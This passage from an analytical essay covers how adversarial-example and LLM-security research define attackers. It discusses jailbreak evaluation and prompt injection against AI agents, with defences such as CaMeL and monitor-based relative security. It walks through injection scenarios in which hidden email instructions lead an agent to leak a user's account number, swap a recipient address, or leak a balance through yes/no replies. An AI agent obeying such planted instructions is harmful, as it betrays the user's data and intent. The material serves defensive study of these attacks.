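| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
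| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A banned visitor in disguise, watched by a camera and guards |
| Anything that carries a required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

The small-change goal best fits attackers whose changes must go unnoticed, but "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing real case of one. People watching a pirated video will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Papers often motivated the goal with an attacker who puts subtle marks on a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but he could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Some attackers do benefit from subtlety, for example because they can keep going longer before anyone notices, but they will accept a visible change if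 an invisible one fails.

Even a model with certificates fails against some of these attackers. Suppose a website filters uploads with the small certified network from the benchmark, and an uploader doesn't care which of his pictures gets through. He submits unmodified pictures one after another. If the network errs as often as it does on the test photographs, it mislabels 55 per cent of them, so he needs fewer than two attempts on average. Against the highest-ranked model he would need about 16. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every certificate remains valid, because none of them covers a picture that the network got wrong.

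Suppose the attacker wants to get one particular picture through, and that picture has a certificate. He can shift the whole picture one pixel to the left. Hardly anyone would notice, but where a black area meets a white one, the pixel values along the edge change by 255, about 32 times the limit. The certificate doesn't apply to the shifted picture, so the network may misclassify it.

Raising the limit to include such shifts would not work, because an attacker who may change each value by 128 can turn any picture into the same plain grey square. A model certified at this limit on both a cat picture and a dog picture would have to label the grey square as both.

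Gilmer and colleagues tried attacks of this kind on a model that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. The model had no certificates, but its developers had used adversarial training, and nobody had broken it within its stated limit. It failed every time Gilmer's team altered only the background pixels, which left the digit easy to read. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked well, required no knowledge of the model, and typically took six attempts.

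### The case for a test bed

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's paper, had helped introduce the small-change goal, and the paper records where he disagrees with his co-authors. He had intended the goal as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. A very small change can't turn a cat into a dog, so the tester knows the correct label of every altered image without having a person check it, as larger changes would require.

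He also rejects the idea that errors on ordinary inputs and errors under attack count equally. Security depends on how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it. The choice between an ordinary and a robust model then depends on how often attacks occur. If the best ordinary model is right on 99.5 per cent of ordinary inputs and always fails under attack, the highest-ranked robust model is the better choice when more than about 7 per cent of inputs come from attackers who use small changes. A company that can estimate its share of such inputs can use this calculation, but it assumes that attackers keep their changes within the limit.

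The goal can also be defended as necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. An attacker who can make any change that preserves a picture's content can also make a tiny one, so a model that fails at 8/255 fails against him too. This argument holds for the pirate, who controls every pixel of his stream. It is weaker for the visitor in disguise, who can't set individual pixel values in the camera's picture, so a failure at 8/255 doesn't prove that he can get in.

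Evidence is mixed on whether solutions carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best defences trained directly on the small-change measure and didn't seem to resist other attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 ranking with several measures of size and reports failures that the usual test misses. But RobustBench points to studies in which models trained this way withstood some unfamiliar changes, or were easier to interpret and to adapt to new tasks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness is worth studying even without attackers, because it measures a kind of progress that accuracy misses. Changes that would fool no person can reduce a model to random guessing, even on tasks where it normally beats people.

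I think these replies justify the goal as a research problem, but not the claim in many papers that a higher score makes a deployed system safer. Practitioners seem to agree. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but considered the subject "futuristic" and had no tools for studying it.

### A game that states what the attacker knows

Research on adversarial examples also lacked a common way to state what the attacker knows. "Black-box" can mean that the attacker sees every label's probability or only the top label, and that he has the training data or nothing. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, therefore rewrote the problem as a game in the style of cryptography:

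1. The defender trains a model.
2. The attacker consults a stated list of oracles, which are sources of information about the model, the training data, the training procedure and any defences. An oracle that answers queries can have a limit on their number.
3. The attacker produces an input and checks it with its own version of the distinguisher, a program that tries to tell adversarial inputs from harmless ones. If the input fails the check, the attacker can try another.
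4. The defender runs the real distinguisher on the input. If it raises an alarm, the attacker loses.
5. The model labels the input. The attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the particular wrong label the attacker wanted.

For the standard goal, the distinguisher only checks whether any value has changed by more than 8. With a different distinguisher, the same game can model the pirate's or the spammer's attack.

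The oracles can be partly ranked. Anyone with the weights can calculate the probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can read off the top label, so access to the weights is the strongest of the three and access to the top label is the weakest. The training data and the model's answers can't be ranked against each other, because neither can be worked out from the other.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers, narrowed them to 20 by quality and relevance, and used this scheme to compare the published results of nine. On undefended models that classify ImageNet photographs, one attack that saw only the top labels caused errors 99.5 per cent of the time. Another attack, which never queried its target but trained models of a similar kind on the same data, caused errors 93.5 per cent of the time on average. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives little protection if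 the attacker can get similar data, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. The comparison is rough, since the attacks had different limits, and none of the papers adapted its attack to a defence.

They also replaced the usual success rate with a score that accounts for the model's ordinary mistakes. The score is the square of the error rate under attack minus the square of the error rate on unaltered inputs. For example, an attack that raised one model's error rate from 24.4 to 95.6 per cent scores 0.85. The score has a similar purpose to advantage in encryption, but squaring makes it hard to interpret. An attack that raises the error rate from 10 to 30 per cent scores 0.08, while one that raises it from 70 to 90 per cent scores 0.32, although both add 20 errors per 100 inputs.

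The game makes the attacker's knowledge precise, but the hardest part of the problem is now defining the distinguisher. Fenaux and Kerschbaum want it to match human perception, and acknowledge that nobody has a mathematical account of human perception. In the chosen-plaintext game, the referee can check that two messages have equal length by counting, but here the referee would need a program that reliably recognises when a picture still shows the same thing. Gilmer and colleagues had noticed that the best programs for judging this are neural networks, which attackers can fool.

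### Text and malware

A size limit makes even less sense outside images. Adding "not" to a contract is a tiny change that reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) describes a partial remedy that represents words as lists of numbers, so that words with similar meanings lie close together, and limits how far an attacker may move from the original. This works better for single words than for whole sentences.

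A malware author has to keep the program working but can change anything else about it. He can encrypt the harmful part and generate a different decryption routine for each copy, which changes nearly every byte, whereas changing one byte at random may stop the program from running. According to Vorobeychik, malware detection researchers know this, but most still assume a limit on the size of the change. He adds that fields measure size differently largely out of habit, without analysing what attackers can do.

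Gilmer and colleagues prefer goals that start from a real attack. Their example is a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed for deliberately misspelled words. The filter could still make mistakes, but it addressed what spammers were doing at the time. However, such a goal belongs to one application and can become outdated when attackers change their methods. Papernot asks whether a security definition can be independent of the application, and here that seems only partly possible. The general form, in which the attacker must cause an error while preserving something, fits images, text and malware. The difficult part is specifying what the attacker must preserve, which somebody still has to do for each application.

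### Chatbots and the missing winning rule

Researchers at least agree that an attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce harmful text despite its safeguards, but researchers have no agreed definition of "harmful". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field has moved from a well-defined problem it couldn't solve to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

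The small-change goal limits how much an attacker may alter a picture because the correct answer depends on the picture, and an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled the model. Such a limit doesn't help with chatbots, because a chatbot should never give out instructions for a bomb, whatever the input, so there is no original text to stay close to. The attacker may write anything, over many messages, and in some studies may even retrain the model. But counting every input that leads to harmful text as an attack would include a request to repeat a harmful paragraph that the user has just typed, which reveals nothing new.

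Since no formula can decide whether an attack succeeded, testers usually ask another language model to judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a program similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses. Human judges without expert knowledge often can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work either.

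Strong attacks on chatbots are also harder to find. A program can follow the gradient to a strong attack on an image classifier because pixel values can change gradually, which words can't do. In the studies that Rando and colleagues cite, human experts still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of security for a chatbot than for an image classifier. Companies also update the leading chatbots without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

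Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say the worst case has barely improved. A third is that researchers have turned from toy problems to real ones, a change Gilmer and colleagues had asked for in 2018. Rando and colleagues agree that showing a real danger is valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly.

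To measure progress, however, they recommend narrow problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length. The history of the small-change goal partly supports this, because its exact rules let other researchers refute bad defences and measure the rise from 44 to 74 per cent. But the same history suggests that defences would become good at the prefix problem without necessarily resisting an attacker who rephrases the request.

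Some attacks on language models do have a winning rule. If a document that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions to send an email, a tester can check whether the agent sent it.

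## Prompt injection: security games for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model tools, such as functions that read an inbox or fetch a web page, and carries out the calls the model writes. Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarise a new email. The agent can fetch web pages, and it has her account number in memory from an earlier task. An attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number added to the end of the address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives the number, while Alice sees only a summary.

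The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The model receives Alice's request and the email as one stream of tokens. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), he writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of its input and only read the rest. He also dismisses detectors that catch 99 per cent of attacks, because an attacker will search for the 1 per cent they miss.

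### One game without an attacker and one with

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines security for such systems with games like the one for encryption. It describes an AI system as two kinds of algorithm, learning and inference. Learning runs in rounds, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, each of which updates the model on a sample of the world's data. Inference takes a prompt, a context (background material such as retrieved documents) and the model, and returns a result. For an agent, the result can be a short program. Alice's request produces one that reads the email, calls the model again to summarise it and shows her the summary.

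A single predicate φ, which is a rule with a yes-or-no answer, determines whether a result is acceptable for a given prompt and context. An acceptable result must be correct, useful and harmless.

The completeness game describes normal operation. The referee trains the model, and an algorithm that has not seen the model picks a prompt and a context. The system is p-complete if φ accepts the result with probability at least p, whichever efficient algorithm does the picking. In the security game an attacker picks the prompt and wins if φ rejects the result. The game's designer decides which of these powers the attacker also has:

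| Power | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| See the model | Read the weights, after training or between rounds |
| Query the model | Try out prompts and contexts before attacking |
| Tamper with training | Replace the data in a round of learning |
| Write the context | Supply the documents or tool results that the model reads |

The referee discards trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The attacker's advantage is

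Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

If a system fails on at most 5 per cent of requests in normal operation and an attacker makes it fail on 25 per cent, the advantage is 0.2.

The completeness game covers every efficient algorithm that could pick the input, including ones that write emails with hidden commands, although the game has no explicit attacker. A p-complete agent therefore already resists any injection written without studying the model, and an attacker who can only write the input has an advantage of at most zero. The security game adds attackers who examine the model beforehand or corrupt its training.

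Under this strictness, a model that always fails counts as perfectly secure. If a single known prompt nearly always makes a model fail, p is close to 0, so the expected failure rate is close to 1 and no attacker can gain a noticeable advantage. The advantage is meaningful only when p is high, and no current language model would have a high p if the input can be the worst prompt anyone knows. A usable definition would have to measure p on a stated population of ordinary requests.

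### Whether confidentiality rules out usefulness

Villa and colleagues conclude that the existing approach to keeping training data confidential conflicts with completeness. They take their definition of confidentiality from the distinguishing game of Salem and colleagues, in which the attacker picks two training sets that differ in one record and guesses which one the model was trained on.

The proof uses a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs from n labelled photographs. The attacker swaps the label on one photograph, then on a second, and continues until every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat". Each swap changes one record, so if no attacker has an advantage above ε, measured from one half, each swap can change the model's behaviour only slightly. But a useful classifier must give opposite answers at the two ends of the sequence. Adding up the steps shows that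 its accuracy is at most

1/2 + nε.

With a million photographs and an ε of one in a billion, the classifier is right at most 50.1 per cent of the time, barely better than random guessing.

With the same photographs and an ε of one in a hundred thousand, the formula allows an accuracy of 1,050 per cent, so it sets no real limit. The conflict arises only if confidentiality means an advantage far below 1/n, as it would in encryption. Differential privacy never guaranteed that, because its designers knew that a negligible ε makes the output useless. At a privacy parameter of 1, a distinguishing attacker can reach an advantage of 0.23 on this scale, and developers have trained accurate image classifiers under such limits. The theorem is correct, but it only restates the known reason for choosing a noticeable ε.

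The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm treats the two labels as interchangeable names, which is reasonable for a classifier trained from scratch. But a model that learned the word "cat" in earlier training can label the photographs correctly without learning much from the private records, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

Villa and colleagues would rather keep confidential records out of training, or add a condition to φ that the result must contain no confidential information. The added condition is not enough for an agent that holds its user's data. Suppose the agent answers a stranger's email with "yes" if Alice's balance is above some amount and with "no" otherwise. Neither word is confidential, but the stranger learns about Alice's balance from which one the agent sends. φ can't rule out this leak because it applies to only one answer at a time.

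### Splitting a goal into modules

The other main result concerns goals with several parts. If φ requires a result to be both harmless and helpful, a developer can build a module for each requirement. A creative module proposes a helpful answer, and a "boring" module reads the request and the answer and judges whether the answer is harmless. If it rejects the answer, the user gets an empty one. According to the theorem, the combined system succeeds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two modules, so rates of 98 and 95 per cent would guarantee a combined rate of at least 93 per cent. A similar sum limits the attacker's advantage.

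The proof sketch misses a case. Suppose the creative module writes excellent summaries but always adds Alice's account number. Every summary is helpful, so this module succeeds every time. The boring module rightly rejects every summary, so it also succeeds every time. Alice never gets an answer, although the formula gives a success rate of 100 per cent. The theorem holds if an empty answer counts as acceptable, but then a system that never answers anything also has a success rate of 100 per cent.

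Part of the idea still holds if an empty answer counts as harmless. A harmful answer can then reach Alice only when the boring module makes a mistake, whatever the creative module does. A developer can therefore limit harm by studying only the boring module, but has to show separately that the creative module usually produces answers that are both helpful and harmless.

The boring module still has to recognise harm, which is difficult. Villa and colleagues accept that it may need to be about as complex as the module it checks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some models no filter can both recognise harmful prompts and run much faster than the model.

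### CaMeL: a policy enforced outside the model

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, defends against prompt injection without trying to recognise malicious text. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python before anything reads the email. For Alice's request, the plan reads the email, passes it to the quarantined model for a summary and displays the result. The plan contains no call that fetches a web page, so the hidden command cannot make the system fetch one.

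Willison's original pattern fails on some other requests. Suppose Alice asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. The plan must include a call that sends an email, and an attacker who wrote part of that email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore runs the plan in its own interpreter, which tags every value with its source and who may read it. The address came from an email, so its tag marks it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as a rule that emails may go only to trusted addresses. If the address is unknown, the agent can ask Alice. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection can only "alter the value bound to a variable".

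The CaMeL paper does not present prompt injection as solved. Someone has to write and update the policies, and people who must approve many actions may start approving them without reading.

The checks can also stop the agent from doing its job. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of its 16 banking tasks, using two different models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a run on the whole benchmark:

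| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks solved | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, policies off | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 |
| Banking, policies on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 |
| Whole benchmark | 30% (29 of 97) | 0 of 629 |

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The banking result is uncertain because it rests on only 16 different tasks, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 64 per cent. Developers of rival systems ran both tests, and the test on the whole benchmark used an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark. Still, two independent teams found that CaMeL solved well under half of the tasks.

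The first row shows how much of the protection comes from planning before reading. In about two-thirds of the banking attacks, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Adding the policies stopped five more attacks out of 622 but halved the number of solved tasks. The policies aren't superfluous, though, because AgentDojo doesn't test attackers who adapt to CaMeL. In two of the five attacks that succeeded without the policies, the benchmark's user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The plan contained a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file, and without the policies there were no limits on what it could do.

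Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tagging. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable never changes and keeps its clean tag. If the plan emails somebody only when the variable is "rich", the email passes the check and reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who can't influence the plan has to wait for a plan with this structure. But there is no proof that CaMeL's tags catch every flow of information, so nobody knows how many such gaps remain.

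Garby's team therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved a version of noninterference for it in the proof checker Lean. Noninterference means that nothing an observer sees depends on data hidden from that observer. With the best models, their agent solved 75 per cent of the banking tasks, although its planner is allowed to mark selected untrusted values as trusted before the agent reads any outside data. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file. Because the user gave the file authority over the payment, information tracking can block this attack only by refusing every payment that depends on an untrusted file, including legitimate ones.

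Fixing a plan in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with many branches to cover whatever might appear on the screen. This kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. The attacker can't add actions to such a plan, but can disguise part of a page so that the agent takes the wrong branch. A policy is little help, because a click's coordinates alone don't show whether it will log in or delete a file.

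### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference also forbids some leaks that users want. Suppose Alice tells her agent to send her calendar to anyone who emails to request a meeting. An attacker can request a meeting and receive the calendar, so what he sees depends on her private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore replaces the absolute standard with a comparison between the real agent and a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same restrictions but has a model that never obeys untrusted text.

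Suppose Alice's secrets differ between two runs of an agent. The runs leak the difference if the attacker supplies the same content in both but observes something different. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak the difference between two secrets, two runs of the reference agent leak the difference between the same secrets. The reference agent may receive different emails from the real one. An injection that makes the real agent send the calendar therefore adds no leak, because the reference agent would send the calendar in response to an honest meeting request.

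A monitor outside the model allows or denies every tool call and every reading of untrusted text. Dongol proved verdicts for 25 small agents, including these:

| Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Summarises email and can fetch web pages | Leaks |
| The same, but the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email | Secure |
| Sends the calendar on request; an injection asks for the calendar | Secure |
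| The same, with a password reset code in memory; an injection asks for the code | Leaks |
| Alice approves the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks |
| Alice approves the exact text of each message | Secure, unless the attacker can time the messages |
| Tags values as CaMeL does, but sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |

The last agent has the same weakness as the "yes" and "no" replies about Alice's balance. Each message is a harmless constant, but an injected answer based on her notes determines which constant the agent sends. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol leaves that mode for later work.

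The main theorem generalises the second row. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, then every plan is relatively secure. The proof matches the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it silently, so the attacker sees nothing and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same for both. The monitor must withdraw the tools no later than the first reading. If the agent reads the email and only then locks its sending tool, the model can follow instructions in the email before the lock and send whatever is in memory.

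The theorem requires that each injected instruction cause at most one tool call, and that neither Alice's secrets nor the monitor's replies affect when the model obeys. Every call must pass through the monitor, and a refusal must leave no trace that the attacker can see. The theorem assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

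The framework does not cover agents whose model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, because they have no plan to give the reference agent. Foerster and colleagues describe this design as the standard one for agents that use a computer.

Dongol's definition covers only leaks, so it doesn't count an injection that makes the agent delete Alice's files or pay the wrong person without revealing anything. The definition also ignores usefulness, since a monitor that denies every call counts as relatively secure. Under the theorem's rule, an agent that must reply after reading the email could no longer do so. Developers therefore have to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks, much as Villa and colleagues use two games.

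The comparison can also allow a serious leak. Suppose the plan lets anyone submit one guess at Alice's four-digit PIN and learn whether it is correct. For any two PINs, some guess tells them apart, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair. An injection that makes the real agent send the whole PIN therefore doesn't count as an additional leak under this definition. Dongol gives a stricter version, in which the reference agent's emails can't depend on the secrets. The theorem about withdrawing tools holds for this version.

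Claude, Anthropic's model, helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. This verification shows that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that an actual agent meets the conditions.

### When nobody can define "harmful"

Villa and colleagues acknowledge that φ is "not implementable". An assistant asked about the next meeting might reply, correctly but uselessly, that it is the one after the current meeting, and people disagree about what is harmful. The game's referee therefore can't tell who has won. Theorems about such a game are still possible, because a proof may hold for every φ. Semantic security was awkward to use for a similar reason, but Goldwasser and Micali found an equivalent condition that a referee can check. Nobody has yet found an equivalent condition of this kind for helpfulness.

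*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides agent security into four checks at each step: whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user authorised, whether the action serves that goal, whether the instruction came from an authorised source, and whether information stays within its permitted boundaries. The same command to delete a file can pass or fail, depending on who gave it and why. But the checks require knowing which input caused the model to act, which Siu's team treats as an ideal that may have no perfect implementation.

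Narrower rules avoid the difficulty. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, plant a unique string, such as another customer's secret, in the material an agent reads. The attacker wins if the response contains the string or a forbidden command, which a program can check. From the attacker's success rate they subtract the rate at which the same outcome occurs with harmless text, as the encryption game subtracts the success rate of blind guessing. If the string appears, the agent is insecure, but the check would miss a paraphrase of the secret, so a clean result proves little. They also distinguish a warning in the prompt from enforcement. A warning leaves the planted string where the model can read it, while a filter removes the string, so the model could output it only by guessing.

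These rules largely answer the objection for actions. A policy can forbid fetching the attacker's page without any theory of harm, because whether the agent fetched it is a matter of fact. The rules don't help with the text Alice reads. An injected email could make the quarantined model leave out the sender's name and report that her bank wants her to call a certain number. The agent makes no forbidden call and her account number stays private, so neither CaMeL's interpreter nor Dongol's monitor would block the summary. To reject it, a program would have to judge whether the summary represents the email fairly, which is the kind of judgement φ was supposed to supply.
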